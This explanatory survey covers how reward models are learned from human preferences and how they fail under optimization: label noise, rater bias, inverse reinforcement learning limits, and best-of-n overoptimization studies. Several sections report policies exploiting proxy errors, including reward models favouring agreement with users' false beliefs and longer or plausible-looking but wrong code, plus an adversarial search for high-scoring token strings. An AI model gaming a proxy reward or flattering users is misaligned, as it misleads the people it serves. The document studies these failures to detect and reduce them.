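Most learned utility functions come from human choices, such as which of two responses a person prefers, what an expert does, or which reward a designer writes down. Learning from these choices requires a model of how people choose. Mistakes that are random in the way the model assumes average out as data accumulate, but if mistakes depend on the content of the options, more data can increase confidence in a wrong answer.

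### From choices to scores

Suppose a person compares two responses with true utilities $V_1$ and $V_2$. Random utility models assume that the person perceives each utility with noise, as $V_i + \epsilon_i$, and picks the response with the higher perceived value. The noise distribution determines how choice probabilities translate into utility gaps.

In Thurstone's model, from the 1920s, the noise is normal. If each $\epsilon_i$ has standard deviation $s$, the person picks response 1 with probability $\Phi\big((V_1 - V_2)/(s\sqrt2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

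The Bradley–Terry model follows from Gumbel noise, for which $P(\epsilon \le x) = e^{-e^{-x}}$. Let $T_i = e^{-(V_i + \epsilon_i)}$, which is smaller for the response that seems better. Then $P(T_i > t) = e^{-t e^{V_i}}$, so $T_i$ is exponentially distributed with rate $e^{V_i}$. The smaller of two independent exponential variables is the first one with a probability equal to its share of the total rate:

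$$P(1 \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1} + e^{V_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}}.$$

Inverting this gives $V_1 - V_2 = \ln\frac{P}{1 - P}$. A choice probability of 0.73 means a gap of 1, and 0.99 means a gap of 4.6.

RLHF normally uses the Bradley–Terry model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the $U$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The likelihood depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves. Scores for different prompts therefore can't be compared.

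The noise $\epsilon$ differs from the error $X$ because it is drawn anew at each comparison, while $X$ is fixed for each response once training ends. Gumbel noise has an exponential upper tail, but this does not give $X$ an exponential tail. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and data are unlimited, $U$ matches $V$ up to a constant per prompt, however noisy the individual choices were. The noise is useful because a person who never made a mistake would reveal the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between them.

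Assuming the wrong noise distribution can reverse the order of two responses even with unlimited data. Suppose the noise is normal, scaled so that the difference of two draws has a standard deviation of 1. Response A is 2.3 better than B. Response C is 1.2 better than D, which is 1.2 better than B, so C is 2.4 better than B and the best of the four. If people compare only A with B, C with D and D with B, a Bradley–Terry fit puts A 4.5 above B and C only 4.1 above B. It wrongly ranks A above C because it stretches one large gap more than two small ones. This cannot happen if people compare every pair equally often, because the fitted order is then the order of average win rates.

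### Noise that averages out

Suppose that 10% of labels flip at random. A response that people would choose with probability 0.99 then wins $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.892$ of its comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks from 4.6 to 2.1:

| True choice probability | True gap | Observed probability | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.580 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.820 | 1.52 |
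| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.892 | 2.11 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.900 | 2.20 |

With unlimited data, the fitted function ranks the responses in the same order as the true utilities, so best-of-$n$ would pick the same response. But it distorts the sizes of the gaps, since no fitted gap between two directly compared responses can exceed $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This matters when a system weighs risks. If the last two rows compare a good response with a bad one and with a disastrous one, a gamble with a 60% chance of the disastrous response and a 40% chance of the good one has higher expected utility under the fitted function than the certainty of the bad response. Under the true utilities, the gamble is worse.

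Flips also slow learning. At a flip rate of $\eta$, detecting a slight preference takes about $1/(1 - 2\eta)^2$ times as many comparisons as it would without flips. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 100 times as many at 45%.

Recent experiments mostly agree with this picture. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless label. The results followed the same trend as without noise, though slightly less closely. The theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of an 8-billion-parameter reward model's training labels with random ones. The model's score on a standard benchmark was 0.80 with 25% random labels, 0.76 with 50% and 0.53, close to chance, with 100%.

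Label errors can shrink the scale of a reward model's scores with little loss of accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped up to half of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on them. With 10% of labels swapped, an 86-million-parameter model lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy at predicting preferences. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved at a swap rate of 16%, compared with 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model. With unlimited data, any score gap in a Bradley–Terry model should halve by a swap rate of 25%, so the larger model's result probably reflects how finite training handles noisy labels.

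With half of the labels swapped at random, the data contain no information about preferences, and best-of-$n$ selection using a reward model trained on them did not improve responses, as scored by a model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own score for the selected response still rose with $n$, as any score that varies between responses would. The smaller model's scores became more correlated with length, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39. Since random labels don't favor long responses, the preference for length must have come from the network or its training.

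### Bias that more data confirms

Suppose a short response's true reward is 1 higher than a long one's, so a careful rater picks it with probability 0.73. But in 40% of comparisons, raters don't read closely and pick the longer response. The short one then wins only $0.6 \times 0.73 = 44\%$ of the time, and the fitted function scores it 0.25 lower than the long one. With 100 comparisons, the fitted function would still get the order right by chance about one time in ten, but with 10,000 it almost never would.

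The resulting error can be independent of $V$, in which case its tail depends on how length varies. If padding makes responses worse, the error can instead be largest for bad responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* adds that such a bias can look harmless in the preference data, where the rewarded feature may accompany quality, but do harm in deployment if the feature no longer accompanies quality there.

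Agreement with the user is another such feature. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when a reward learned from unlimited data favors responses that endorse a user's false belief. Let $P(a \succ c)$ be the probability that raters prefer an agreeing response $a$ to a correcting response $c$. If Bradley–Terry is the right model, the average learned reward is higher for agreeing responses exactly when

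$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(a \succ c)}{1 - P(a \succ c)}\right] > 0,$$

where the average is over pairs drawn from the reference policy.

The learned reward can favor correction on average even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose agreeing responses beat 90% of corrections with probability 0.6, but lose to the other 10%, which are excellent, with probability 0.99. They win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average log-odds of winning are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.6 \approx -0.09$, so the learned reward favors correction on average. If Bradley–Terry is only approximately right, the average log-odds must be above zero by some margin to guarantee that the learned reward favors agreement on average. With all probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 and an average fitting error of 0.01, average log-odds above 0.21 are enough.

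To test this, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They propose subtracting an agreement penalty from the reward, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

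Using AI judges does not remove the problem. A reward learned from another model's judgments inherits that model's blind spots, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

Raters may also disagree. If 70% of raters always prefer response A and 30% always prefer B, the labels look the same as if every rater chose A with probability 0.7. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Raters' combined preferences can also form a cycle. If equal groups of raters rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score. In that case, defining $V$ for the group is as much a problem as learning it.

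### Correcting for flips

Developers can correct the choice probabilities exactly if every label flips with the same known probability. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that raters make more errors on complex or ambiguous prompts, while most corrections assume uniform error rates. In another of Wu's experiments, reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Unlike random flips, the reversed close pairs consistently taught the model the wrong order.

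People's judgments also seem least stable on close pairs. Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses and then, on some trials, showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many justified the choice they hadn't made. This suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check, though it does not measure how often their original choices were wrong.

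*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models a separate flip probability for each pair, based on its content. This is more realistic, but the labels alone don't determine the flip probabilities. If 60% of raters choose A, the true choice probability might be 0.6 with no flips, 0.8 with a third of labels flipped, or 0.2 with two thirds flipped. Assuming that fewer than half of the labels flip is enough to recover which option is preferred, but recovering by how much takes a stronger assumption.

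### Rarely compared options

Scarce data can create extreme errors even if every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options worth 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third option wins that comparison with probability $1/(1 + e) \approx 0.27$. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the third option's fitted reward increases relative to the first's, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. A policy that fully maximizes the fitted reward then picks the third option over the first. No KL penalty prevents this if the reference policy gives the third option any probability, because a finite penalty cannot offset an infinite reward.

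A few more comparisons don't always prevent this. If raters compare each of 1,000 options with the same baseline ten times, and every option is as good as the baseline, there is a 62% chance of an extreme form of the optimizer's curse, in which at least one option wins all ten comparisons and gets an infinite score.

For any fixed distribution of comparisons that connects the options, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true utilities as data accumulate. The estimate can be inaccurate when some comparisons remain rare however large the dataset gets. Zhu and colleagues show that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which the fitted model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds any chosen level with probability at least 0.09. In practice, fitted scores stay finite because developers stop training early and neural networks generalize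 across similar responses.

After each pass of training the model on the data, the remedy moves each label from a definite win or loss toward the model's current prediction. Pairs that are compared often change the model before their labels soften much, whereas the label of a pair compared only once moves close to a tie before the pair has much effect on the model.

Bayesian shrinkage also keeps the scores finite. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the gap, the most probable gap after one comparison is 0.40 instead of infinity. A policy that fully maximized the score would still pick the third option after its lucky win, but a KL-penalized policy would favor it only slightly.

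### Preferences and biases in behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions over many steps, without asking for comparisons. The learner needs a model of how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this model a planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A planner $p$ maps a reward function $R$ to a policy $p(R)$ and includes all of the person's biases and limitations.

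Even perfect knowledge of a person's policy doesn't rule out any reward, because for any reward there is a planner that produces the observed behavior. Someone who keeps losing money at poker might be trying to win but playing badly, or might be good at losing on purpose. A system that can't rule out any of these rewards may suffer at least half of the worst possible regret, as with the corrupted rewards of Everitt and colleagues.

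A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help, because several absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person has no preferences and just follows this policy.
- The person is perfectly rational and values each action they take for its own sake.
- The person is perfectly irrational and hates every action they take.

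Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also gives an equally good fit with almost the same complexity. The paper further claims that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones, but supports this only with qualitative arguments about how complicated human biases are.

A rater who reliably picks the worse of two responses produces the same labels as a reliable rater with the opposite tastes, so assumptions about how rational people are have to come from something other than their behavior. RLHF assumes that raters choose the better response more often than the worse one. This assumption is reasonable for most comparisons, but it fails when a bias is strong enough to reverse the choice.

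### Harmless differences between reward functions

Some errors in a learned reward don't matter because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if three kinds of change can turn one into the other.

Positive rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It preserves the ranking of policies by expected reward, though with a fixed KL penalty it changes how strongly the system optimizes the reward.

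Potential-based shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except at the start:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

A designer can reward a robot for approaching its goal without changing which policy is best, as long as the robot loses that bonus when it moves away, because every policy's total reward then changes by the same amount. Otherwise, the robot can collect more reward by going back and forth.

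The remaining change redistributes reward among an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. For example, a certain reward of 5 is equivalent to a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

The size of $X$ can therefore be misleading. The proxy $U = V + 1000$ has a huge error but is harmless. If $V$ only ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, the proxy $U = -V$ is never off by more than 0.02, yet it reverses every preference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a distance that first removes shaping and redistribution and then rescales both rewards to the same size. This distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways.

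### Which wrong models of people still work

The 2022 paper determines what errors each standard model of behavior can tolerate. One model assumes people always act optimally. Boltzmann rationality assumes a person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking $a$ and then acting optimally, and $T$ is a temperature. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to $Q$. Maximum causal entropy assumes people trade off reward against keeping their actions random.

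| Assumed model | What the learner can get wrong | What it still recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behavior | nothing | |
| Boltzmann rationality | the temperature | the ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann rationality | the form of the noise, if better actions remain possible and the best are always likeliest | the optimal policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | the weight on randomness | the ranking of all policies |

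None of these models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how the environment responds to actions. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can choose a reward of 1 now or 1.5 after five steps. The later reward is worth $0.9^5 \times 1.5 \approx 0.89$ to them now, so they tend to take the immediate one. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99, and is given the correct temperature and immediate reward, attributes the person's impatience to a smaller later reward, which it infers to be 0.93 instead of 1.5.

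In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that however small a mistake about the discount factor is, the distance between the learned and true rewards can exceed any level below 0.5. This is because the true reward may include a shaping term multiplied by a large constant $K$, which has no effect on the person's behavior under the true discount factor $\gamma$. Under a slightly different discount factor $\gamma'$, the term no longer cancels and leaves a remainder of $K(\gamma - \gamma')\Phi(s')$, which is large if $K$ is large enough.

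Small errors in the observed behavior cause a similar problem. If two opposite rewards are weak compared with such a shaping term, a person acts almost at random under either one, so a tiny change in the data can make the learner infer the opposite reward.

These are worst-case results over a very wide set of rewards, so they do not show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid these worst cases, as long as the true reward isn't among those excluded.

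### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A reward function that a designer writes down is also a human choice. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat it as evidence about $V$. They assume that designers test rewards in a training environment and tend to write down ones that lead to good behavior there:

$$P(U \mid V) \propto \exp\!\left(\kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_U}[V]\right).$$

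Here $\pi_U$ is the behavior that results from optimizing $U$ in the training environment, and $\kappa$ describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over $V$. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the method assumes we know which rewards the designer could have written and how the robot would behave under each.

In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer doesn't mention it. Any reward for crossing lava would have led to the same behavior in training, so the stated reward provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains uncertain about it. If the robot maximizes the average over possible values of $V$, and lava is as likely to be good as bad, it still walks straight through. To make it cautious, Hadfield-Menell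 and colleagues have it maximize the reward under the worst of several plausible versions of $V$.

"Inverse Reward Design" simulates a robot that treats its stated reward as evidence about the intended reward and avoids risk where it is uncertain. This robot entered lava much less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. It did less well when the stated reward depended on a classifier that was trained without examples of lava and sometimes labeled lava as the target. Its caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

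The method protects against omissions only if the training environment gave the designer no reason to notice them. Suppose the training map contains flower beds, the robot tramples them, and a designer who cares about flowers overlooks this. The designer could have written a reward with or without a penalty for trampling, and trampling lowers the true reward by 2 if the designer cares about flowers. The method wrongly treats the missing penalty as evidence that the designer doesn't care, and this evidence is stronger when $\kappa$, the designer's assumed competence, is higher. Starting from even odds, the missing penalty lowers the probability that the designer cares to 19% if $\kappa = 1$, and to 0.009% if $\kappa = 5$.

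Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes. They also note that the true reward must be among the candidate rewards. If the robot describes terrain by its color values and every candidate is a linear function of those values, probably none of them matches what the designer wants.

Combining several sources of evidence can worsen the effects of a wrong error model. Suppose two methods estimate the same quantity as 0 and 10, each with an assumed standard deviation of 1. Multiplying their likelihoods gives a confident estimate of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.7, even though a value of 5 is almost impossible under either method's likelihood alone. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues that such a conflict shows that at least one model of the human is wrong, and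 that the system should become less certain.

"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" gives the example of an assistant that books flights for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The paper's method, which extends inverse reward design, keeps a range of trade-offs between price and time open, so the assistant can ask her before booking. The method relies on a conflict between what Alice says and what she does to reveal the mistake. If both reflect the same bias, the assistant has no reason to ask.

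## What measurements of reward models show

Most reward models measured so far give light-tailed scores, yet optimizing against some of them lowers true utility. Independent normal error cannot explain this drop. The measurements suggest that the errors depend on whether a response is good. The clearest failures so far are in code generation.

### Substitutes for true utility

Nobody can observe $V$, so every study uses a substitute. One is a larger reward model, called the gold model. It can score millions of responses cheaply, but any mistake it shares with the proxy counts as true utility. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using a gold model leaves out the gap between its labels and what people want. The other substitute is a checkable answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. This is closer to $V$, but it exists only for some tasks, and the grading program can make mistakes.

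The tail of the error is harder still to observe, because researchers usually see only the distribution of $U$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, a heavy-tailed error does show up there. For any $c$,

$$P(U > t) \ge P(V > -c)\, P(X > t + c),$$

because an option with $V > -c$ and $X > t + c$ always scores above $t$. A light-tailed proxy then implies a light-tailed error. Without independence, the inference fails. A proxy that gives ordinary scores to rare disasters can have light-tailed scores and a heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues mention that $U$ can be light-tailed while $V$ and $X$ are both heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual.

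### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

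Let $d = \sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the gold score to zero before optimization. These curves fit the results for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. If both curves peaked at 4 nats, reinforcement learning would lose its whole gain at about 30 nats. Best-of-$n$ would lose its whole gain at 16 nats, but reaching that divergence takes about 24 million samples.

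The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using data up to $n = 1000$ and held when tested up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

The decline rules out independent normal error, under which $\beta$ would be close to zero, and every other independent error with a log-concave density, including exponential error. Independent heavy-tailed error remains possible unless the gold score falls below its starting level of zero. The fitted curves eventually fall below zero, but a formula that works up to 10 nats is weak evidence about what happens far beyond that range.

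Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues interpret as better robustness to unfamiliar responses. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with proxy size. They also estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy during optimization. If the constants stay the same and each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$. This prediction, which they did not test, implies that fresh labels would reduce the later decline without affecting the part of the error that resembles independent noise.

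Two other findings limit what developers can infer from a divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score, presumably because training also changes the policy in ways unrelated to reward. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was about the same as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

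### How the peak grows with data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a formula for the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reaches with a given proxy. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and values of $n$ up to 8192. The peak score grew roughly as $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

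The formula comes from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and provides no information about any others. If each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, a policy can choose among about $2pM$ responses that it knows something about. The expected gain is therefore at most

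$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{D, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Beyond a divergence of about $\ln(2pM)$, more data would be needed for any further gain.

The fit was good, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the smallest proxy. But a formula with $\ln M$ in place of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit that proxy almost equally well, and the square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. The experiment also differs from the model in that the test prompts were all new, so none of the responses under selection had appeared in a comparison. The proxies had to generalize from similar ones, which the model represents only through the constant $p$.

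The model also doesn't explain overoptimization. Its best proxy is the expected true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers expected true reward. The model predicts how high true reward peaks, but the decline after the peak must come from errors it leaves out.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails directly in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model.

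One of their tools was the Hill estimator. It takes the $k$ highest scores $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$ and compares them with the next highest:

$$H_k = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}.$$

If the tail follows a power law with index $a$, the logarithm of this ratio is exponentially distributed with mean $1/a$. A plot of $H_k$ against $k$ should then level off at $1/a$. For a light tail, $H_k$ should keep falling toward zero as the estimate uses fewer, more extreme scores.

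On Llama's texts, Starling's scores looked approximately normal, and the Hill plot never leveled off. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but Starling's were harder to interpret because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range, which would correspond to a power law with index 5. Kwa and colleagues consider this result consistent with a light tail and give more weight to Llama's texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

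In a sample of 30,000 exponential scores, the Hill estimate $H_k$ would be about 0.24 for the top 1,000, 0.15 for the top 100 and 0.11 for the top 10. An exponential tail can therefore produce a value near 0.20. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate. A score of 12 above a cutoff of 10 contributes $\ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$, but after adding 90 to both it contributes only 0.02. Since training on comparisons leaves the zero point of a reward model's scores arbitrary, a Hill estimate for such a model is partly arbitrary too.

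### Searching for extreme scores

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for 133-token sequences with high Starling scores, adapting a method for finding text that bypasses a chatbot's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.2377, but its probability under Llama was about $e^{-1340}$.

They then considered a policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its divergence is about $0.01 \times (1339.70 + \ln 0.01) \approx 13.35$ nats. They give its gain in average score as $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329) = 0.02571$, but the product is 0.0190. Their figure would be correct if Llama's average score were −0.3329, so they may have dropped a minus sign. The gain is tiny either way. If scores were normally distributed, keeping only outputs that score above a threshold could raise the average by about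 4.9 standard deviations at the same divergence.

This is weaker evidence for a light tail than it seems. The calculation uses the probability of one sequence, whereas the theorem about heavy tails concerns the total probability of all sequences that score at least as high. That total could be far larger, and a policy could then reach the same average score at a much lower divergence. The search also ran for only 1,000 steps and covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it could have missed much higher scores.

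### Light tails and overoptimization together

These measurements seem to conflict with the overoptimization curves. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and true utility, or possibly to heavy tails that their search missed. They add that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, might have had heavy-tailed errors that public ones lack. Nobody has settled the matter by measuring the tails of the proxies that produced the original curves.

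Later studies with checkable answers support the view that a reward model's error depends on the true reward, at least for some models and tasks. When each answer is either right or wrong, independent error implies that right and wrong answers have score distributions of the same shape and that best-of-$n$ never does worse than picking at random, but recent measurements contradict both.

### Best-of-$n$ with checkable answers

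Gui and colleagues first used one language model to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. Accuracy clearly declined in only one of the 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and scoring method. When Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at $n = 256$ (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8).

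When the researchers replaced each question with a note saying it had been omitted, the clear decline disappeared, so the missing questions were not the whole cause. Without the note, the answer appeared as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply, a format the reward model may not have been trained to handle.

Grading may also have contributed, because the program that checked the answers looked for a final answer in a box. In the failing case, the top 1% of answers by score were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average and contained a box 2.6 percentage points less often than the rest. Some of the apparent errors could therefore have been correct answers without a box.

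Gui and colleagues then turned to a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, written by four language models. It covers five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. With 13 reward models, this gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. In 59 of them, the four highest-scoring responses were correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were on the Python task, where they made up nearly half of the reward models:

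| Reward model | Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best $n$ | Accuracy lost between best $n$ and $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Where the best $n$ is 1, selecting by score is worse than choosing at random. The losses for Nemotron, InternLM2-7B and Starling are too large to be due to chance, so their errors on this task cannot be independent of correctness. Starling is also the reward model whose scores looked normally distributed on Llama's texts, so light-tailed scores on chat responses evidently don't ensure that a reward model will select correct programs.

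The incorrect programs with the highest scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs. They were also more likely to run without syntax errors, include documentation and come with an explanation, but they contained fewer examples and tests. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with a reward model that has learned what good code looks like without being able to tell whether the code works.

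Whether selecting programs by reward improved correctness also depended on the reference distribution, here the programs written by a particular language model. With the reward model Eurus, Llama 3 8B's top-scoring programs were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than its average program. Claude 3 Haiku's top-scoring programs were correct 12.7 points less often than its average program.

### Predicting which reward models will fail

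Gui and colleagues tested whether a small labeled sample can identify these failures in advance. They split the prompts for each combination in half. On one half, they compared the accuracy of the top four responses with the average accuracy of all responses. If the top four were less accurate, they used that half to choose the best limit on $n$ and measured the limit's effect on the other half.

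A limit clearly helped in 9 of the 130 halves. The tail measure predicted these cases with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, too close to tell which measure predicts better. This makes sense because the failing reward models also ranked typical pairs badly. In simulations, a reward model can rank 83% of pairs correctly and still fail at the top, so a separate tail measure could matter, but this dataset contains no such case.

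The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without labels, reached only 0.355. In this dataset, at least, the upper tail of $U$ did not predict which reward models would fail.

On the six failing combinations, limiting $n$ improved accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Picking responses at random, with higher probabilities for higher-ranked ones, improved it by the same amount.

### How right and wrong answers score

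Yano and colleagues studied much larger samples, using a dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, and six public reward models scored the responses. Across three sets of mathematics answers, correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of answer set and reward model, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. The largest difference in variance was a factor of 3.5. Of the individual cases, 71% had both a higher average for correct answers and a larger variance for incorrect ones.

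Best-of-$n$ eventually fails on fewer problems than this pattern suggests. The pattern would imply failure on most problems if the scores were normal, but in 12 of the 18 cases, the scores of incorrect answers have a longer tail on the low side than on the high side. Much of their extra variance therefore comes from very low scores, which do no harm when a system selects the highest. For one reward model, the scores of incorrect answers departed from normality mainly through asymmetry rather than heavy tails. Yano and colleagues found that a normal distribution fit these scores on only 9% of problems. Student's $t$ distribution, which has heavy tails, did no better, but a skewed normal distribution fit 41%.

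The estimated crossover point, where incorrect answers catch up, also varies between reward models. With the reported means and variances for grade-school problems, the formula gives $n \approx 18$ for one model and more than $10^{16}$ for another.

### Stopping early

Yano and colleagues also tested their early-stopping rule, which fits two normal distributions to the unlabeled scores. After at least 32 responses, it stops if the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread and the estimated crossover is no later than the current number of samples. These are the accuracies for four reward models with a planned $n$ of 8,192:

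| Reward model | All problems: no stopping / stopping | Declining problems: no stopping / stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% / 37.3% | 3.7% / 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% / 37.6% | 17.9% / 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% / 39.4% | 4.9% / 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 34.3% / 35.0% | 5.7% / 11.6% | 32% |

Without stopping, accuracy over all problems rose up to $n = 8192$ for each of these reward models. Accuracy declines sharply on the problems where overoptimization occurs, but these were selected because it occurs there, so their average does not show how common it is. On those problems, the stopping rule prevented between 29% and 44% of the accuracy loss after $n = 32$. Its more reliable benefit is reducing the number of samples by a fifth to a third with almost no loss in overall accuracy.

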